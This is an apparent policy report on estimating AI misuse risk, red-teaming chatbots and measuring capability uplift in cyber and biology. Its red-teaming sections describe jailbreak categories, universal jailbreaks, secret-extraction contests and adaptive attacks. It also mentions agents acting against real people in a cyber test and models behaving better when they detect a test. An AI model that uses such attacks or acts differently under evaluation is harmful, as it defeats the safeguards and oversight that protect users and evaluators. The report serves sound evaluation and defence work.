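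Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that public online access to a system as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. They chose most of the inputs themselves and present the result as an illustration.

The estimate of added harm starts from a baseline of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage, taken from *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* by the research organisation GovAI. The baseline is the sum of about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in costs to businesses and $100 billion in extra spending on defence. Its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and that uncertainty alone would put the added harm anywhere between about $14 billion and $136 billion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024,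 so a model based on reported losses would give a far smaller figure.

About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as email fraud. Defenders also use AI against these crimes, but the calculation leaves that out. If defenders prevented all of this harm, about $18 billion would remain. That is still well above $1 billion, the damage from a single incident that California law treats as catastrophic, although an annual total made up mostly of small crimes is not directly comparable to the damage from one incident. The conclusion that public access adds substantial harm therefore still holds when the assumptions about the baseline and defence change, but it depends on the team's own estimates of how much AI helps attackers.

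Models like these can also miss harm, because they cover only the scenarios somebody chose to include. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on their workshop, suggest that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can show that a risk is serious or help officials compare defences, but it cannot show that a system is safe. The models also go out of date quickly. In late 2025, when a leading system solved about 55% of the 40 hacking problems in Cybench, Murray and colleagues treated solving all of them as a future level of capability. By July 2026, the best score had reached about 93%, so Anterola and colleagues excluded Cybench from their own work.

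### Forecasts of biological risk, and what happened

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the figure was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies and suppliers of genetic material also adopted strong safeguards.

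Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, before FRI published the results. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of about 1.5%.

A later experiment suggested the opposite. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which beginners attempted laboratory tasks with or without chatbots. The percentages below are the shares of beginners who completed all three main tasks.

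| | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was small enough to be due to chance. The virologists did worst, possibly because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, though the groups were too small to generalize from. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

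The experts had therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult test, and forecasters later overestimated how much chatbots would help beginners in a laboratory. The 1.5% estimate relied on the test as a sign of practical danger, but it was a weaker sign than it seemed. But the trial used systems from mid-2025, and today's are much more capable. The forecasters said their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with chatbots and 5% without.

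The size of the harm can matter as much as its probability. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that a large increase in the number of science graduates able to carry out an attack would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. It equates this higher risk to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point increase gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If the average were 100,000, the same probabilities would imply 850 additional expected deaths a year.

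Nobody will be able to check such figures against events for a very long time. The chance of ten years without an epidemic of this kind is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and still 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for human extinction by AI. The first is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing similar has ever happened. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but there is no equivalent theory of how AI and its governance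 will develop. The third is to point to the forecaster's record, but that record doesn't show how well they can predict events unlike any they have forecast before.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the last point with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1% and so greatly exaggerates the rarest risks. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better, or about a trillion using the Brier score. This assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 would be enough, but no panel has answered that many either.

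Estimates of these risks also vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. FRI later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government cannot fairly restrict people's freedom on the basis of such numbers. They don't object to forecasts of AI milestones, which people can check.

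The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. A government that refuses to spend $10 million a year on a measure that would certainly prevent a $10 billion disaster is acting as if the disaster's annual chance were below 0.1%. Writing the figure down lets other people challenge it. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI would increase it.

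This reply shows that officials cannot avoid making a judgment, but not that a panel's median is a good one. It is more useful to work out how likely the disaster must be to justify a measure, and then see who thinks it is less likely than that. If a cheap measure is worthwhile at any probability above 0.01%, both the concerned group and the sceptics should support it. If a drastic one needs a probability above 5%, the two groups will divide over it, and averaging their estimates would hide the dispute. This approach is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice to choose policies that help across a range of possible risks. But they add that the policies should help even if the risk is negligible, which would rule out some reasonable precautions.

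Their objection is much weaker for fraud or extortion, where analysts can correct their models using the attempts and losses that occur every year. It is strongest for a single probability of extinction, because no one has observed any part of such an event. Biological attacks fall between the two, since researchers can test some of the steps but have hardly any record of attempts.

A number is also a poor choice when its unit leaves out much of the harm. Murray and colleagues count only money, so their totals omit psychological harm and deaths. Fry argues that calculations of risk can reproduce existing inequalities because they reflect the interests of whoever decides what to count. A dollar total, for example, gives more weight to a theft from a wealthy investor than to the loss of a poor family's savings. In such cases officials can describe who would be harmed, how, and what evidence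 would change their view. They can still use a risk model without calculating a number. Anterola and colleagues set out a chain of steps for biological attacks, found too little evidence to support a figure, and published a list of the missing evidence instead.

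## Red-teaming: how to run it and how to read the result

Red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its failures, can provide some of the evidence missing from risk models. The attackers often try to get past a chatbot's safeguards, which include its training to refuse dangerous requests and separate filters on its inputs and outputs. A method that gets past these safeguards is called a jailbreak. A red team can show that a system fails in a particular way, but it has much more trouble showing how often that failure will happen, or that it never will.

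### From war games to chatbots

The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s for the side that played the Soviet Union against a blue team that played the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes how computer security specialists then used the idea to work out how an adversary might attack a network. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Within a year, a US executive order on AI mentioned it eight times. The order, since revoked, defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", but did not settle who should do the testing, with what resources, or what should happen to the results.

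The best-known early exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They held 17,469 conversations, according to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* notes that each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, or less than two and a half minutes per task for anyone who tried them all. The event introduced many people to red-teaming, but it could only find problems that appear quickly.

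Attacks on chatbots are also usually harder to repeat, explain and rate for seriousness than the network break-ins that security specialists were used to. A chatbot may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, nobody may know why, and reasonable people may disagree about whether the answer was harmful. Most of the choices in a red-teaming exercise are meant to deal with these difficulties.

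### Deciding what to look for

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it.

Suppose a benefits agency has built an assistant that answers claimants' questions and can look up their records. The agency should ask its testers to try to obtain another claimant's home address, as a violent former partner might. This instruction specifies the attacker, the harm and what counts as a successful attack. If the agency only asks testers to find "anything harmful", they may spend their time getting the assistant to swear.

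Testers should attack the whole product, because the weak point may lie outside the model. Microsoft's team found that one AI video service relied on an outdated component, which let an attacker reach the company's internal systems by uploading a specially made file. Prompting the model would not have revealed this flaw. The team also found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated mathematical ones, which take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model. Real attackers mostly use simple attacks, so a team should try those first.

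Some failures happen without an attacker. Microsoft's testers have posed as people in distress to see how a chatbot responds. They have also asked an image generator for pictures of bosses and secretaries, running each prompt 50 times, to count how often it made the boss a man. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an innocent user gets it by accident than when someone has worked to extract it. So the benefits agency should also test what the assistant tells a claimant who mentions suicide.

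### Choosing the testers

Specialists are essential where only an expert can tell a dangerous answer from nonsense. Bullwinkel and colleagues relied on them for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons because AI graders were unreliable in those fields. Specialists are also more likely to get enough time. In two of the six company and public exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, testing lasted six or seven months before release. But specialists are scarce, and whoever picks them influences which dangers they look for.

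**Members of the public** bring experience that a professional team may lack. Rumman Chowdhury, whose organisation Humane Intelligence helped run the DEF CON event, makes this case in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. Public testers' main disadvantage is lack of time. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced testers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task and concentrated on harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones could go untested.

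**Automated testers** can make far more attempts than people and repeat each one to see how often it works. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers hundreds of thousands of attempts to get three Anthropic models to comply with 7,826 harmful requests. Automated attacks can now also be sophisticated. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. But a program that works from a list of harmful requests will not discover kinds of harm missing from the list.

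A mixed team is usually best. The benefits agency could run an automated test for breadth, hire a few security specialists to attack the records system, and invite staff from a domestic abuse charity who know how abusers trace people.

Who employs the testers also matters. Feffer and colleagues point out that a developer's own staff have a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it usually have no power to block it. Outside testers therefore help most when the developer must publish their recommendations and its response.

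### Settling access, budget and rules

Testers with an ordinary user's access face the same obstacles as most attackers, so their results are realistic. Deeper access lets them find more in the same time. The law firm Burges Salmon describes how the UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse with access the public never gets, including versions of the models that do not refuse requests. These versions show testers what a full answer looks like, so they can tell whether a jailbreak has extracted real help or only a vague imitation. Developers may hesitate to share them for security reasons, but without them, testers may mistake an incompetent answer for a dangerous one.

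The amount of testing should match the attacker the agency has in mind. An afternoon of testing may approximate what a curious teenager would try, but not what a foreign intelligence service would. The team should fix the number of hours or attempts in advance so that the developer can't stop the exercise when the results look good.

Rules keep an exercise fair and safe, but they can make it less realistic. In January 2026, more than 80 testers from 14 countries met in Singapore to try to extract secret information from seven AI applications. IMDA, the Singapore government agency that ran the event, banned them from working together or overwhelming the applications with automated guesses (IMDA, 2026). These bans make sense in a contest with prizes, but criminals share methods and automate their attempts, so a company that tests under such rules may underestimate what criminals can do.

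Other rules protect people outside the exercise. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. The benefits agency can avoid much of this danger by using a copy of the system that is cut off from the internet and filled with invented claimants. The agency should also let testers stop when they need to, since some of them will spend days reading disturbing material.

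### Defining and grading success

Singapore has tried two very different definitions of success. In its first exercise, in late 2024, 54 experts in language, society and culture from nine countries looked for cultural bias in four models. They posed as ordinary users and flagged answers they considered biased, and trained graders then accepted or rejected each one. One flagged answer was a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, for whom the model had picked names that matched ethnic stereotypes about gambling, drink and drugs. A tester from another region could easily have missed the stereotypes.

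IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives success rates of 49.2% in English and 67.2% in the regional languages. Each rate is the share of the answers flagged by testers that graders accepted, not a share of all the prompts tried. A tester who sent 100 prompts, flagged two answers and had one accepted would have a success rate of 50%. The rates therefore partly measure how often graders agreed with testers, and do not measure how often an ordinary user would meet a biased answer.

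The testers produced 1,335 accepted examples in half a day, which is better evidence that such bias is easy to find. They used a single prompt for 86% of them, although the scoring encouraged this by giving three points for a success with one prompt and one point for a success with three.

Grading was the hardest part of the project. Graders had to call each answer harmful or harmless, even in borderline cases. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked where to look for a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar, which could be regional bias or sensible advice. Some testers made a model choose between two ethnic groups, and it may have just picked whichever was named first. Asking again with the order reversed would help show whether it did.

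The 2026 exercise did not require such judgments because the organisers hid a piece of text in each application, and a tester succeeded by submitting it. IMDA could then calculate the share of all attempts that succeeded.

| Kind of attack | Success in English | Average success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Using differences between languages to hide the intent | 48% | 59% |
| Changing how the text is written or encoded | 22% | 53% |
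| Using social or cultural pressure | 38% | 26% |
| Disguising the request as another task | 46% | 47% |

Safeguards that work in English may therefore fail against some kinds of attack in other languages. In the most extreme case, the same question extracted the secret on the first attempt in Khmer but took 58 attempts in English. The percentages are weak evidence about commercial products, because the organisers built the applications for the contest and gave one of them almost no safeguards.

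Many harms cannot be measured by looking for a hidden piece of text, so testers increasingly use AI models as graders. A stricter grading rule will usually produce a lower success rate from the same answers. The Italian institute counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed, whereas an earlier version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority of three. People should check a sample of the grades, especially those on which the judges disagreed.

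Whatever the definition, testers need to record every attempt, including the failures, so that they can calculate a success rate. They also need to record the exact version of the system, its settings and the whole conversation so that others can repeat the attack.

### Fixing and retesting

Finding a flaw only helps if somebody fixes it. In one of the quickest cases, US government testers found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker remotely control a user's session and impersonate that user. Burges Salmon reports that the testers' attack worked about half the time and that OpenAI issued a fix within one business day.

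The testers should then repeat the original attack and try new variations, because a repair may block only the wording that the developer saw. It helps to keep some successful attacks secret from the developer and use them only in the retest. The retest should also include harmless requests, because safety measures can make a model refuse those too. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which such measures led models to refuse to explain how to buy a can of cola.

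Microsoft repeated this cycle several times for its Phi-3 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect the cycle to ever produce an unbreakable system. They cite theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing an answer, some prompt will bring it out. The realistic aim is to make an attack take more effort than it is worth to the attacker.

### What a clean result proves

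Suppose an automated tester asks the benefits assistant for other people's addresses 1,000 times and never gets one. The assistant could still leak an address on rare occasions. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and no attempt affects another, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n. So 1,000 failed attempts show only, with 95% confidence, that the chance of success per attempt is no higher than about 0.3%.

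Even a low failure rate may be unsafe, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.3% chance of success, someone who makes 500 attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰).

| Clean attempts in the test | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of success in 500 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 78% |
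| 10,000 | 0.03% | 14% |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1% |

The last column is the worst case the test cannot rule out, and the true chance of failure may be much lower. But it shows why a human team can seldom establish that a serious failure is rare enough, and why automated testing is so useful for this.

Even these figures are too optimistic if the attempts are not independent. A thousand rewordings of ten basic attacks may reveal little more than ten separate attempts would, and if ten attempts all fail, a failure rate of up to 26% for the model's defences is still plausible. Real attackers also learn from each refusal. In the Italian institute's earlier study, the models blocked nearly all the fixed disguises, and attacks that adapted to the model's replies caused most of the remaining failures. A test that used only fixed disguises would have made the models look much safer than they were.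 A result with no failures is even weaker evidence of safety if the model detected the test and behaved better than it would in real use.

The independence assumption fails most badly once someone finds a method that works. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the UK institute's red team, describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that consistently extracts harmful and accurate information over many exchanges. An attacker may need a thousand attempts to find one, but after that the next attempt will probably succeed too, as will attempts by anyone who gets a copy.

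Dependence between attempts can help the defender. If the agency blocks an account after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker whose requests each have a 0.3% chance of success has only a 6% chance of succeeding before losing access. This protection is weak if the attacker can easily open another account.

Repeating an attack can also make a system look worse than a single attempt would. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that in early UK tests, models gave harmful responses in 90 to 100% of cases when researchers repeated the same attack five times. If one success in five was enough to count, and the attempts were independent, a model that responded harmfully to 37% of single attempts would have reached 90%. Both the single-attempt and five-attempt rates are useful, but readers need to know which one a report gives.

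### How long experts need to defeat safeguards

Testers can also measure safeguards by the effort it takes to defeat them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. The institute has nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

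The 40-fold increase is real progress, but it comes from comparing only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas. Part of the difference is that the first expert could use a method that was already public, while the second had to invent one. The protection can also disappear quickly, because if the new method leaks, later attackers won't need to spend seven hours finding one.

Safeguards also vary greatly within a single system. Davies reported that experts took about five hours to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies also reported that models with published weights were about 15 times easier to break. More capable models are not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute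 concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

By May 2026, the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This may mean strong safeguards have spread beyond biology, but one result is weak evidence for that. Six hours would discourage a casual user but hardly a criminal group, which could spend a working day on the attack.

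The research organisation FAR.AI instead estimates the cost in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports testing four leading models under identical conditions for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costing less than an estimated $14,000. Identical conditions make the comparison fairer than one between separate exercises, but the $14,000 figure is only a lower limit and applies to the attacks FAR.AI tried.

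### Whether the term means anything

The main criticism of red-teaming is that people use the word for very different activities. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises and surveyed 104 research papers. Some teams had a precise target, such as a threat to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". Some consisted of experts, others of paid members of the public or of language models. The results of two red-teaming exercises may therefore not be comparable.

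Outsiders also had little chance of reproducing the results. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, none came with a full account of costs, and developers often gave too little detail for anyone to judge whether they had fixed the problems. All six exercises found problems, but no developer withheld its model as a result. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater".

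Feffer and colleagues also argue that researchers concentrate on the wrong harms. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that they think everyone rejects, such as leaks of private data. This part of their criticism is weaker. They put bomb-making instructions in the first group, partly because similar information is easy to find elsewhere, but few governments would want testers to ignore such instructions. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* more usefully argues that testers still look mostly for technical flaws in models when they should think critically about the whole system.

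Bullwinkel and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing red-teaming from benchmarking, in which every model answers the same questions so that the scores are comparable. Red-teaming is a search for problems that nobody has written questions about yet, so it is unreasonable to expect two teams to find the same ones. Feffer and colleagues themselves found that every exercise uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had apparently missed. But if one team reports that an attack works, another team with the same system and instructions should be able to confirm it and estimate how often it succeeds.

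Reporting has improved in this direction. At DEF CON in 2024, participants tested an open model called OLMo for major flaws rather than one-off jailbreaks, as the winner explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), a panel from the model's own safety programme judged the reports and paid participants who showed that the public needed to know more about the model's purpose, capabilities or dangers. A report could therefore lead to a change in the model's documentation, which other people could check. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* welcomed the event's attention to process and rigour.

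Feffer and colleagues also published a list of questions for anyone planning an exercise. It covers the version under test, the choice of testers, their resources, whether others could reproduce the work, and who is responsible for fixing problems. The Microsoft team proposes recording each finding under the same five headings: system, attacker, method, weakness and harm. Both proposals are voluntary, so a developer can still publish much less.

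### How to spot a weak exercise

Many of the same points help a reader judge a published report.

| Warning sign | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The report gives no number of attempts or hours | "No serious problems found" could be the result of one afternoon's work |
| It gives a success rate but does not say what the rate is a share of | Flagged answers, single attempts and requests with five tries each produce very different figures |
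| It lists the harms tested but not those left out | Readers may assume that the testers covered everything |
| The testers used an earlier version or only the bare model | The released product may have different safeguards and other weak points |
| They used only fixed prompts, or only English | Adaptive attackers and speakers of other languages may succeed much more often |
| The developer chose the testers and does not publish their recommendations | Nobody outside can tell whether it ignored a warning |
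| The developer says it fixed the problems but describes no retest | The same attack may still work in different words |

Some omissions are justified. The UK institute and its partners would be reckless to publish a working jailbreak for biological misuse. But a developer can usually disclose the number of attempts, the hours spent, the cost, the grading rule and the retest results without helping an attacker, so security rarely justifies omitting them.

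## Testing dangerous capabilities and measuring what AI adds

A red team can show that an attacker could get an answer a chatbot is supposed to withhold, but finding out whether the answer is useful takes other tests. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the model can do a dangerous task, whether it helps a person do that task better than they could without it, and whether that help leads to more harm in the world.

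Testing what a model can do and measuring what it adds can give sharply different results. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with a little scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Some had help from an unreleased model, and the others had only a search engine. Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical plans it had helped with. By the study's criteria, however, those plans were not materially better than the ones people wrote without the model. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the study could not measure harm.

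### How a capability evaluation works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A capability evaluation uses benchmarks or purpose-built tests to find out whether a model can do a particular task. The testers' choices can greatly change the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, is a good guide to those choices.

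Most of AISI's tasks are short and self-contained. The model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. These tasks are easy to score, but each covers only a few skills, and a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges.

Testers also decide how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) the model may use. AISI allows 2.5 million for each short task, but up to 100 million on a cyber range. The lower limit keeps scores comparable from year to year but understates what the newest models can do. AISI found that even on the cyber range, allowing more than 100 million tokens would probably improve results.

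The software around the model, known as a scaffold, matters too, because it lets the model run commands and try again after a failure. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web pages in Chrome. Apart from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, no model took full control of the engine with the standard scaffold, but one of those models did so for two of the flaws with a proprietary scaffold.

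A score is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how hard the tasks are for people. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its short tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given reliability. Under the 2.5-million-token limit, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate is least certain for the best models, because only six of the tasks take eight hours or more and few experts have attempted those.

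Finally, testers have to decide what counts as success. On another benchmark that Cheng and colleagues describe, Mythos exploited 157 of 898 known flaws in the intended way within two hours each. Including attacks that worked through a different flaw raises the total to 226. The broader count is more relevant to estimating what an attacker could do, since an attacker can use any flaw that works, but a researcher studying a particular skill needs the narrower one.

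The number of attempts also matters, as it does in red-teaming. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that one set of OpenAI's hacking tests counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, while AISI reports the average for single attempts, so the scores are not comparable.

### Low scores and high scores

A low score shows that the testers did not get the model to do the task, either because the model is unable to do it or because they may have allowed too little effort or used a poor scaffold. A refusal can also be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, counted refusals as zeros when they tested models alone on one set of virology tasks. That is reasonable for measuring what a product will do for an ordinary user, but it is of little use for estimating what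 the same model would do for someone who had removed its safeguards. A test meant to rule out a danger should use a version that does not refuse, and at least as much effort as a likely attacker could put in.

High scores mislead when people draw too broad a conclusion from them. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, suggest asking what somebody is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with PhDs score only 65%. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weak evidence about its ability in other sciences, and hardly any evidence of a general ability to reason.

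The same test applies to the written virology questions on which OpenAI's o3 outscored most experts. A novice at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it properly, judge whether the model's answer makes sense, and then carry it out by hand. The questions cover only one part of that, and only a trial with novices can show whether they can manage the rest.

### Experiments with people

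An uplift study is a controlled experiment. Researchers recruit people who resemble likely misusers and randomly assign them to work with or without AI. Both groups normally have the internet, since an attacker would have it. With random assignment, the more talented people can end up mostly in one group only by chance. The researchers decide in advance what counts as success, and the graders should not know who used AI. The more participants there are, the smaller the difference the experiment can detect.

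The early studies tested planning on paper. In January 2024 OpenAI published an experiment with 100 people, half of them biologists with PhDs and half students. With access to GPT-4, the biologists' written answers scored 0.88 points out of 10 higher for accuracy and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND studied 15 teams planning biological attacks with or without models from the summer of 2023 and, according to Gupta and colleagues, found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old.

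*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) moved the experiment into a laboratory. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey failed to predict this trial's results. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals, equipment and safety training, but no instructions. One group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The other had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

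Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

The trial is good evidence against a tripling of the success rate, and stronger evidence against the fivefold increase that would have led Parry and colleagues' forecasters to raise their estimates of outbreak risk. But it cannot rule out a doubling, which might matter a great deal to a government, so it did not show that AI makes no difference.

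The range is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the actual rate without AI, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need more than 600 people, four times as many as took part.

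The AI group did somewhat better on measures of partial progress. In growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it seems more likely that AI helped modestly than that it didn't help at all.

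This may be partly because people used the models badly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also frequently recommended the wrong materials. More practice and better models could reduce both problems. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would also have to do.

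AI helped much more when the whole task was on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised accuracy roughly three-and-a-half-fold, from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy.

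The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49% and the novices using them scored 25%. A study of novices can therefore underestimate what the same model would add for someone who knew when to trust it.

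The gap between computer work and laboratory work may also narrow. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that combine biology and software, including writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In three laboratory experiments, a robot running code from an OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly. If robots become easy to use, a novice's lack of manual skill will matter less, and Hong and colleagues' result will be a less reliable guide.

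Gupta and colleagues' study, run mostly by Amazon staff, is much larger, with 527 participants, but the researchers graded only written plans. Its main strength is that they defined "material" uplift beforehand. The improvement had to be statistically significant, be at least 10% of the grading scale, and appear both when people wrote a new plan with AI and when they used AI to revise an old one. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its filters, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

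However, in the test of revised plans, participants wrote a plan without AI on one day and improved it with AI on another, but nobody revised a plan without AI. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from having a second day. The definition is also strict, so failing to meet it doesn't prove that AI gave no help. For example, when people revised the chemical plans with AI, the practical, non-scientific parts improved, but not enough to meet the definition.

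### Choosing the comparison

Uplift depends on both the model and what the control group has. In one of their virology tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper. AI brought no benefit: average scores were 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues think providing the paper removed most of AI's advantage, which had been in finding the right source. Mistakes in the task instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the result.

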